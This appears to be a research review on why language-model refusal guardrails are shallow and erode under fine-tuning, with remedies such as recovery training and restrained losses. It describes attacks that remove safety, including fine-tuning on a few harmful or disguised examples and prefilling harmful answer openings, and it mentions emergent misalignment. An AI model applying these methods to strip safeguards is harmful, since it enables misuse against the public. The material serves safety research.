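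They also accept that adding or removing a refusal direction lets researchers control refusal at a particular layer of a particular model. This does not show that the model stores safety in a stable region that researchers could protect without affecting other learning.

The two sides nearly agree on the practical question. Wei and colleagues found a small set of weights that refusal needs more than other abilities do, but their own tests also showed extensive overlap, and freezing the weights gave no useful protection. The claim of separability is true of a limited part of the mechanism but describes the guardrail as a whole poorly.

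### A pull back towards pre-training

A guardrail might be fragile because it is trained on far less data than the model saw in pre-training, regardless of where the weights store the guardrail. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, starting from the link between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text. They therefore treat training as compressing several datasets with one model of limited size.

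Suppose D₁ is the pre-training data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set used for later fine-tuning. D₁ contributes most to the total length, so the model saves the most bits by continuing to fit D₁ well. As D₃ grows, the fit to both older datasets changes, but at very different rates:

rate of change for D₂ ≈ constant × (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × rate of change for D₁

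Olmo 3 7B Instruct's earlier training data are about 1,800 times the size of its SFT mix. By this formula, later fine-tuning would disturb what the model learned from the SFT data on the order of 1,800 times as fast as what it learned before. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the weak spring, which represents the smaller dataset, much further than the stiff one.

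The theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. Order matters in practice because the latest data usually have an outsized influence, which is how a few billion tokens can turn a text predictor into an assistant. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a particular heavy-tailed pattern, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. Finally, the theorem concerns how well a model fits its datasets, which may not correspond to how often it refuses requests.

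They tested the idea in two ways. The first test measured what they call resistance. They saved three checkpoints during one pass of SFT and collected answers from each, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. With Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, for instance, the loss was 0.159 going from the second checkpoint to the first and 0.202 going from the first to the second.

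Some of the gaps are tiny, the smallest being 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two losses also come from different answers, and an earlier checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict. A later checkpoint has also already passed through the earlier one's state. The experiment is therefore consistent with a pull towards pre-training, but also with other explanations.

The test of rebound bears more directly on guardrails. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline levelled off, supposedly because the models were already close to their pre-trained behaviour. The initial decline was faster in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training than in those with less.

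In the experiments by Guo and colleagues and in *LoX*, by contrast, models with more safety training kept more of their refusal. Those studies used benign data, while Ji and colleagues used unsafe answers, which may explain the difference. Still, the results show that more safety training doesn't always make a model revert more strongly.

Base models refuse a fair share of harmful requests, so a model that fully returned to its pre-trained state would still have a weak guardrail. If a fine-tuned model complies more than its own base model on the same test, fine-tuning must have done more than return it to that state. In Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B had a harmfulness score of 2.12 after training on unsafe answers, compared with 1.90 for its base model. The other four models scored lower than their base models.

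### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic have a different account of post-training, the training that follows pre-training. They call their version the persona selection model and credit the idea to earlier writers. In this account, predicting stories, speeches and forum posts requires a model of the people in them, so a base model learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

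On the persona view, the Assistant refuses because of the kind of character it is. A base model can already produce a scrupulous adviser or a henchman, and safety training makes the adviser much more likely. The training needs to add little that is new, which would explain why fairly small amounts of data have a large effect. The persona view is therefore consistent with much of the evidence that guardrails are thin, but it does not treat them as a separate layer.

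The strictest version treats each training example as evidence about which character is speaking:

P(character | example) ∝ P(answer | request, character) × P(character)

In an example with invented numbers, a model starts with even odds between two characters, one careful and one that complies with any request. A refusal to help with fraud is eight times as likely from the careful character, so training on it moves the odds to 8 to 1 in that character's favor. A correct solution to a mathematics problem is about equally likely from both, so training on it leaves the odds at about 8 to 1. Detailed help with fraud is eight times as likely from the compliant character, so training on it brings the odds back to about even. Marks and colleagues consider this strict version of the picture somewhat too strong for the evidence.

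Besides the reuse of features from pre-training, Marks and colleagues cite other work that fits the general picture. It found an "Assistant Axis" in chat models, a direction in their hidden states tied to behaving as an AI assistant. The same axis exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Human traits also sometimes show through in the assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for the public, mentions that Claude told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a tie.

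If a guardrail is only a thin coating, the damage from later training should depend mainly on how much the weights change or how much data the training uses. If training instead selects a character, the damage should depend on what kind of character would write the answers in the new data.

Experiments on insecure code favour the second prediction. Researchers trained models to write code with security holes in answer to ordinary requests, and the models' responses in unrelated conversations then included wishes to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests were explicitly for insecure code. The answers and the amount of training were nearly the same, but in the second case writing the code was not a sign of malice. An account based only on the size of the change does not obviously explain the difference.

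The effect of benign data is harder to explain with the persona picture. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, 100 ordinary instructions were enough to make a Llama model comply with most harmful requests. A careful assistant would also answer such instructions helpfully, so they should be weak evidence for a character that complies with everything. If the mere absence of refusals suggested such a character, almost any dataset could count as evidence for it after the fact. A fairer test would measure other traits as well. If fine-tuning selects a different character, honesty, tone and caution should shift along with refusal, but if it only removes a thin layer, they should stay mostly the same.

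Marks and colleagues also report evidence that some aspects of refusal do not come from a character learned in pre-training. The few features that appear only after post-training often concern refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes behaves like the Assistant when it is not writing the Assistant's part. When the researchers gave it the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, with no chat format, it always changed the subject.

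In another test, a user wrote that they would give a harmless or a harmful task depending on a coin flip, and the message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants, its base model usually gave the two results roughly equal probability. The Assistant's traits may have come to affect everything the model writes, even a user's message. Alternatively, post-training may have added something like a content filter to a system that otherwise still simulates characters, in which case "layer" would be a fair word for that part of the guardrail.

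## How far into an answer safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If training did little more than make such openings likely, a model that starts differently may go on to answer the request.

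### Comparing two models token by token

To find where training changed a model, researchers take a harmful request x and a finished harmful answer y, and run the aligned model and its base model over the same text. At each position t, they compare the two models' probabilities for the next token using the KL divergence:

KL(t) = Σ P_aligned(v) × log [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on x and the first t − 1 tokens of y. If the models agree exactly, the result is 0. Here is an invented example in which only two tokens are possible at each position:

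| Position | Aligned model | Base model | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "I" 0.90, "Sure" 0.10 | "I" 0.20, "Sure" 0.80 | 1.146 |
| Tenth | "the" 0.75, "a" 0.25 | "the" 0.80, "a" 0.20 | 0.007 |

The first value is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or 1.354 − 0.208.

Qi and colleagues measured KL divergence on 330 harmful answers for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and found it much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline for Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

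A low value late in an answer is weak evidence by itself. Any two fluent models will predict many of the same tokens in the middle of a sentence, and Qi and colleagues mention earlier work that found the same decline outside safety. A more direct test is to start the model's answer with part of a harmful one and see how it continues. With five such tokens, Llama 2 7B Chat's harmful compliance rose from almost zero to 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it reached 57.0%. The guardrail is much weaker past the opening, but it still has some effect, since more than 40% of the answers did not get the judge's worst score.

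The model's hidden states may also still reflect the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful answers become easier to detect from these states as the answers get longer. The signal is clear only at the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, which software must insert into the answer, and is much weaker at the answer's ordinary words.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

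Olmo is not the only base model that tends to carry on refusing once its answer opens with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tried several such openings on two others and measured harmful compliance on HEx-PHI:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

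Safety training can therefore produce refusals just by making the opening words of a refusal likely, because the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun.

SFT favours this shortcut because its loss pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the loss pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. An unlikely opening word with p = 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while a later word with p = 0.95 gets only 0.05. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured these probabilities in two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests. For both given refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off.

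Lyu and colleagues also prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. For ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.14C. But the measured probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, where the limit is C, which barely constrains the gradient. They acknowledge that their data support only a weaker version of the theorem's assumption.

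Qi and colleagues point to a second cause: training rarely includes answers that start out harmful. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model's own answers nearly always open with a refusal, it is almost never trained on answers that open any other way.

DPO is a partial exception, because its rejected answers can be harmful throughout. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed such answers at each position. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models for standard DPO and 9.0 for a version that trains in stages. How far safety training reaches therefore depends partly on the training recipe and is not fixed by models predicting one token at a time.

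### Where fine-tuning changes the model most

If a guardrail depends on the first few tokens of an answer, later training can weaken it just by changing how the model predicts those tokens. Qi and colleagues first tested an extreme case, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The loss, the gradients, and the KL divergence from the original model were all largest at the first few tokens. The model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and 87.9% after six.

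Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern of gradients when they fine-tuned the same model on the benign datasets SAMSum, which pairs dialogues with summaries, and SQL Create Context, which teaches a model to turn questions into database queries. An aligned model assigns high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets start with the summary or the query. This difference produces a high loss and large updates at the opening. Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates also affect refusals, which occupy the same positions.

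The timing fits this explanation. After only ten updates, harmful compliance had reached 22.1% with the summaries and 13.6% with the database queries. After more than 600, it was 25.5% and 14.9%, so nearly nine-tenths of the damage came in the first ten. However, the first updates could also be harmful because they are large, regardless of which part of the answer they affect.

### Training on recovery from a bad start

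Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the guardrail with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. Training minimises

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

so the model learns to refuse even though the answer has already begun badly. In half of the cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is incoherent, so neither human writers nor the model itself would be likely to produce it.

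They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions and the model's own answers to them. The table gives harmful compliance for the original model and the retrained one:

| Test | Original | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
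| After fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The model lost little usefulness. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Recovery training prevented nearly all erosion from benign data but gave only modest protection against harmful data. The retrained model had also received more safety training of every kind, including ordinary refusals, so some of its resilience may come from the extra training rather than from depth. Bach and colleagues tested recovery training on Llama 2 7B Chat with another benign dataset, Dolly, and found that it reduced harmful compliance after fine-tuning from 21.4% to 4.4%.

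### Restraining change in the first tokens

The other remedy leaves the aligned model as it is and changes the fine-tuning loss. For the token at position t, let

Δₜ = log P_aligned(yₜ) − log P_new(yₜ)

where P_new is the probability under the model in training. The loss at that position is

lossₜ = (2/βₜ) × log(1 + exp(βₜ × Δₜ))

This multiplies the usual update by 2σ(βₜ × Δₜ), where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is still 0.89 with β at 0.1, but with β at 2 it is 0.02 and learning at that position has practically stopped. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones.

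Because the weight starts at 1, the restraint does nothing during the first updates, when most of the damage happens. Qi and colleagues therefore added a warm-up, in which the size of the updates grows gradually over the first ten steps. They also tested each part separately on Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Restrained loss | Restrained loss, warm-up |
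|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

On benign data, the warm-up alone worked almost as well as the full method. With the summaries, the restraint without a warm-up had almost no effect. These results suggest that abrupt early updates caused much of the erosion, and engineers can avoid those without protecting any particular token. The harmful examples are better evidence that opening tokens matter, because the restraint helped there and the warm-up alone did not.

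Restraining every position equally, with β set to 2 throughout, kept harmful compliance to 0.5% after training on the harmful examples, but the model fine-tuned on mathematics solved only 2.1% of its test problems, compared with 41.7% under the ordinary loss. The need for any remedy varies by model. Even with the ordinary loss, Gemma 1.1 7B's harmful compliance rose from 1.8% to no more than 2.9% after fine-tuning on the three benign datasets.

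### Incomplete learning at later positions

Bach and colleagues interpret this pattern as unfinished training. In their account, early tokens receive stronger gradients, partly because they affect every later prediction, while the training signal for later tokens fades, so some of the base model's behaviour remains deep in the answer.

To locate these parts, they looked for base-favoured tokens, which have a higher probability in the base model than in the aligned model. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 at the first positions and 35 after position 15, compared with 30 and 25 in benign contexts. Most were line breaks, punctuation and other formatting, not harmful words.

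The count is hard to interpret. Probabilities add up to 1, so whenever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the chat model does. Later training has already made those tokens less likely, which could equally be a sign of success. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some differences may come from the change of version.

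A second experiment, by Bach and colleagues, is more persuasive. As Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote its answers, they lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to how strongly it favoured them. In tests where the first four tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, this reduced harmful compliance from 47.5% to 0.2% and barely changed most scores on general tests. The intervention exaggerates existing differences between the two models, so even the small difference late in an answer must point towards safety, though it is too weak to control the output by itself.

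They then built the correction into the weights. Their completion method penalises the 100 most base-favoured tokens at each position and trains the model to imitate a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. The table shows harmful compliance before and after this treatment, first with a harmful opening supplied and then following LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly:

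| Model | Harmful opening supplied | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% → 0.5% | 21.4% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1% → 14.8% | 25.3% → 12.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9% → 44.3% | 24.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% → 16.4% | 10.7% → 4.7% |

In Llama 3.1, the treatment removed more than four-fifths of the harmful compliance caused by bad openings but only about half of that caused by fine-tuning. Token depth is probably one of several reasons for erosion.

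Bach and colleagues also applied the method as a repair after fine-tuning, which reduced harmful compliance on ordinary requests to 1.0% or less in three models. Some existing protective methods did about as well on these requests. When given a harmful opening to the answer, however, models protected by those methods still complied 69% to 73% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the repaired model and 47.4% for the model before fine-tuning. A guardrail can therefore pass a standard test and still be much weaker further into the answer.

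### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before its answer, so its decision to refuse need not depend on the answer's first token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) measured the KL profile of a model trained to assess a conversation before replying. The divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the token where the model states its decision, and gradually faded after it. Training had moved the critical region later in the output and widened it, but the text after the decision still changed little.

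Other studies suggest that whether a model refuses is often settled early in its reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models, including Olmo 3 7B Think and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. They also cut the reasoning short and sampled several answers from the same point. They measured uncertainty as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of those answers that were refusals. This measure is 1 for an even split and 0.19 when 95% of the answers agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2. Turning reasoning on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model became both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

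*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* nevertheless found that the reasoning matters. It sampled several chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, and which chain the model wrote considerably affected whether it refused. On the prompts where the chain mattered most, the first sentence of reasoning often determined whether a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would refuse, and sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. The outcome became clear more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies. Ri and colleagues averaged over all prompts, many of them clear-cut, which may explain their more pessimistic findings.

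Some reasoning models fail near the end of their reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to estimate how likely a model was to refuse at each point in its reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, then dropped abruptly. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. They trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect harmful subject matter rather than a tendency to refuse. But disabling a small share of attention heads, the components that move information between positions, cut harmful compliance to below 10%, which suggests that something does suppress refusal at that point.

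Recovery training also works on reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a 32-billion-weight model continue from 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, and its share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. They then trained two other models with reinforcement learning, starting them from flawed reasoning that was unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones, and rewarding only the final answer. Compared with the same training without flawed starts, this improved safety scores by an average of 12.3% on plain harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, probably because they had practised recovering from needless caution.

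## How ordinary task fine-tuning weakens refusal

When a user asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct how to rob a bank, it declines in one sentence. After Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, it began its reply to the same request with a plan. When they instead trained it for just as long on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still declined. Nothing in either dataset suggests that robbing banks is acceptable, so an obvious difference in subject matter cannot explain why only Alpaca weakened refusal.

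### What counts as erosion

Erosion is a rise in harmful compliance after training that did not aim to cause one:

erosion = harmful compliance after fine-tuning − harmful compliance before

The Llama model complied with 0.7% of 288 harmful test requests before it was fine-tuned on Alpaca and with an average of 46.9% afterward.

Erosion differs from the deliberate removal of refusal in the purpose of the training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues studied both in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). In one test of deliberate removal, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. The share of test requests that received answers with the highest harmfulness grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. They designed ten other examples to break refusal without containing anything that moderation software would flag, and these raised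 the share from 0% to 87.3%, so data that looks harmless can still serve a harmful purpose. Studies of erosion use datasets that other people made for ordinary purposes.

The erosion of refusal does not seem to be just a symptom of general forgetting, in which a model loses many skills at once. If it were, any training that changes the weights enough should cause it, but the same number of updates on GSM8K left Llama's refusals intact. Qi and colleagues had suggested a narrower kind of forgetting, in which the model loses what its safety training taught it. Using probes, Cao and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this, because the fine-tuned models still registered harmful requests as harmful. Guo and colleagues instead place the problem in a later step, where the model turns this information into a refusal.

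On safety tests, a loss of general ability can look like weaker refusal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model learned to reply with a single letter, even to harmful requests that had no answer options. Llama Guard, the moderation model used as the judge, labelled many of these replies unsafe. The reported share of harmful answers rose from 27% before fine-tuning to 49% for the most accurate version of the model. Much of this rise is probably judging error, because a single letter gives no help with a harmful request.

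Erosion differs from emergent misalignment, the name that Jan Betley and colleagues gave in 2025 to the broad effect of training on insecure code. In emergent misalignment, the training data are bad in some narrow way, and the model may then give harmful answers to harmless questions. In erosion, the data are benign and the model carries out users' harmful requests. A test for erosion therefore needs harmful requests, while a test for emergent misalignment can consist entirely of harmless ones.

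### The first demonstration with benign data

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one epoch on public datasets that people use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions. LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images, for which the researchers attached an image encoder to Llama. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. Other researchers now know this test as HEx-PHI. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5, the most harmful grade:

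| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Llama was fine-tuned with Meta's official recipe, so careless settings cannot explain the result. The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset had its own system prompt, which was the same before and after training.

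Fine-tuning weakened refusal more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with all the datasets. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less well, or that the pre-training text may have treated them differently. An average over all categories can therefore understate the risk of the particular misuse that a model's owner should worry about.

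### Which datasets weaken refusal in newer models

Both of those models date from 2023. Cao and colleagues (November 2026) provide the largest controlled comparison on newer ones. They fine-tuned eight aligned models from five families on five benign datasets. Three of the datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and the programming set Code-Alpaca, pair instructions with direct answers. The other two, GSM8K and the medical exam set MedQA, each cover one kind of task. They used LoRA to train every model on every dataset with three random seeds, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the three instruction datasets, again with three seeds, which produced another 18.

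The table gives harmful compliance with LoRA, averaged over the three seeds:

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 47% | 45% | 39% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3% | 26% | 28% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| Ministral 8B | 24% | 66% | 50% | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7% | 21% | 14% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1% | 23% | 38% | 9% | 28% | 0% |
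| Qwen3 14B | 1% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 17% | 19% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1% | 19% | 15% | 19% | 2% | 1% |

Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened when harmful compliance rises by at least 10 points. By this standard, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs of the first seven models, compared with 18 of 21 for Dolly and 15 of 21 for Code-Alpaca. In the other nine runs on these three instruction datasets, compliance still rose by 2 to 10 points. Fine-tuning on MedQA never weakened refusal, and GSM8K did so only in OLMo 2 13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

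The eighth model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Its refusal eroded about as much as that of the larger ordinary Qwen3 models.

How much refusal a model loses depends on the model as well as the data. Among the three ordinary Qwen3 models, the smallest lost the most, which suggests that size offers some protection. But Llama 3.1 8B lost far more than the same-sized Qwen3 8B on the same three datasets. Ministral 8B already complied with about a quarter of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and after one run on Code-Alpaca it complied with 91.7%.

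Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 54% to 84% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on instruction data, compared with 34% to 59% after LoRA. For Qwen3 8B, the ranges were 41% to 71% and 23% to 34%. LoRA may have weakened refusal less because it changed only the attention matrices, each by a low-rank correction. But the learning rates also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of LoRA itself.

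### Style, topic and resemblance to harmful examples

Cao and colleagues connect their result to the distinction Francisco Eiras and colleagues drew in 2025 between instruction-style and task-style data. Code-Alpaca covers a single subject, as GSM8K does, but consists of instructions. Fine-tuning on it weakened refusal in most runs, so a narrow subject alone does not protect a model.

One plausible reason is that an instruction dataset teaches a model to start helping at once, because every answer does so across a wide range of prompts. Harmful requests usually have the same form as these prompts, so the habit carries over to them. Mathematics problems, by contrast, have a distinctive form, so a model can learn to solve them without changing how it responds to a request for help with fraud. This account also fits the earlier finding that benign training changes the model most at the start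 of an answer.

It has exceptions, though. In the later study of token depth, dialogue summaries and database queries both weakened Llama 2 7B Chat's refusals, although each dataset trains a single task. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing such damage, comes with a comparison of 16 combinations of model and subject. Its makers trained four aligned models of 3 to 8 billion weights for one epoch with LoRA, and then averaged refusal rates over seven tests. This table shows the change in percentage points, with a dash for combinations they did not run:

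| Model | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Developers can't predict from the subject of the data alone how much fine-tuning will weaken refusal. Mathematics data did little harm and Dolly did a lot, as in Cao and colleagues' results. But medical data cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate by almost 24 percentage points, while MedQA, a medical question-answering dataset, left the same model's harmful compliance at 1%. Code data had almost no effect on Qwen3 4B but reduced Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%.

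Other researchers look for the cause in individual examples. According to Cao and colleagues' review, Luxi He and colleagues (2024) traced the damage to benign examples that resemble harmful ones, and Zihan Guan and colleagues (2025) traced it to outliers in the data. Hsiung and colleagues instead point to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety training data. These explanations can overlap with explanations based on style. If harmful requests mostly ask for direct, practical help, the benign examples closest to them will probably ask for the same kind of help.

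The explanations lead to different precautions. If style is the cause, a developer could rewrite the answers in a dataset and keep its content. If a few examples cause most of the weakening, finding and removing them would be enough. Cao and colleagues' comparison does not show which explanation is right, because their datasets differ in subject, answer length and format all at once.

### Conflicting results for GSM8K

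Training on GSM8K does much more damage in some studies than in Cao and colleagues' comparison. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on it substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Maini and colleagues also found that it did harm in their experiments on pre-training.

Model size cannot explain the conflict. Cao and colleagues trained the same Llama model on GSM8K, and its harmful compliance fell from 0.7% to 0.3% with each of the three seeds. OLMo 2 13B, the only model damaged by training on GSM8K, is larger than four of the models that were not damaged. In *SafeTune*, refusal fell by less than 6 points in models with 3 or 4 billion weights after training on mathematics.

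The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning does not explain it either. Both studies of Llama 3.1 8B used LoRA. In the study of token depth, full fine-tuning on mathematics did little harm to Llama 2 7B Chat. Cao and colleagues did not fully fine-tune any model on GSM8K, so it is unknown whether full fine-tuning on it would have weakened refusal in the newer models.

The remaining details include the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the safety test, and the choice of test alone can reverse the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and tested it on several sets of harmful requests. By the end of training, the model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a selection of clearly malicious BeaverTails prompts. The most accurate version's share of harmful answers across all sets was 6.9%, up from 5.1% before fine-tuning.

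Fine-tuning on GSM8K therefore seems to do little harm to most models under ordinary settings, but serious harm in a few cases that nobody can yet predict. Cao and colleagues do not explain why OLMo 2 13B was one of these cases.

### Learning rate, batch size and length of training

Training settings can also affect how much refusal weakens, even when the data stays the same. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the recommended 2 × 10⁻⁵, and with batches of 16 to 64 examples instead of 128. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal more.

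The learning rate sets the size of each update. A smaller batch averages over fewer examples, which makes each update noisier. It also means more updates per pass through the data, about 938 for 15,000 examples with batches of 16, compared with about 117 with batches of 128. Qi and colleagues suspect that large, unstable updates push the model further from its safety training. The warm-up experiment in the later study fits this idea.

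Much of the damage comes early. For one of their three seeds, Cao and colleagues tested the LoRA models at several points during training. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median rise in harmful compliance was:

| Steps | Examples seen | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 9 points |
| 50 | 400 | 18 points |
| 100 | 800 | 20 points |
| 200 | 1,600 | 22 points |

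A small dataset is therefore no safeguard, as Guo and colleagues' experiment with 100 Alpaca examples also showed.

Longer training may undo some of the damage that fine-tuning does to safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models with LoRA for five epochs on each of five datasets. Safety generally declined in the first two epochs and then improved. By the last epoch, the two 8-billion-weight models gave about as many harmful answers as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3 4B gave fewer. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was less safe on average than before. Accuracy on the task was also usually highest in the last epoch, so a developer who picks the most accurate version would often avoid the largest loss of safety.

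The later models may not have recovered their guardrail. Qi and colleagues also found that harm did not rise steadily with more epochs, and they suggest that overtrained models get worse at all tasks, including answering harmful requests. Such a model might score as safe because it tried to help and failed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues leave the cause open. To settle it, researchers would have to count explicit refusals and failed attempts separately at each epoch.

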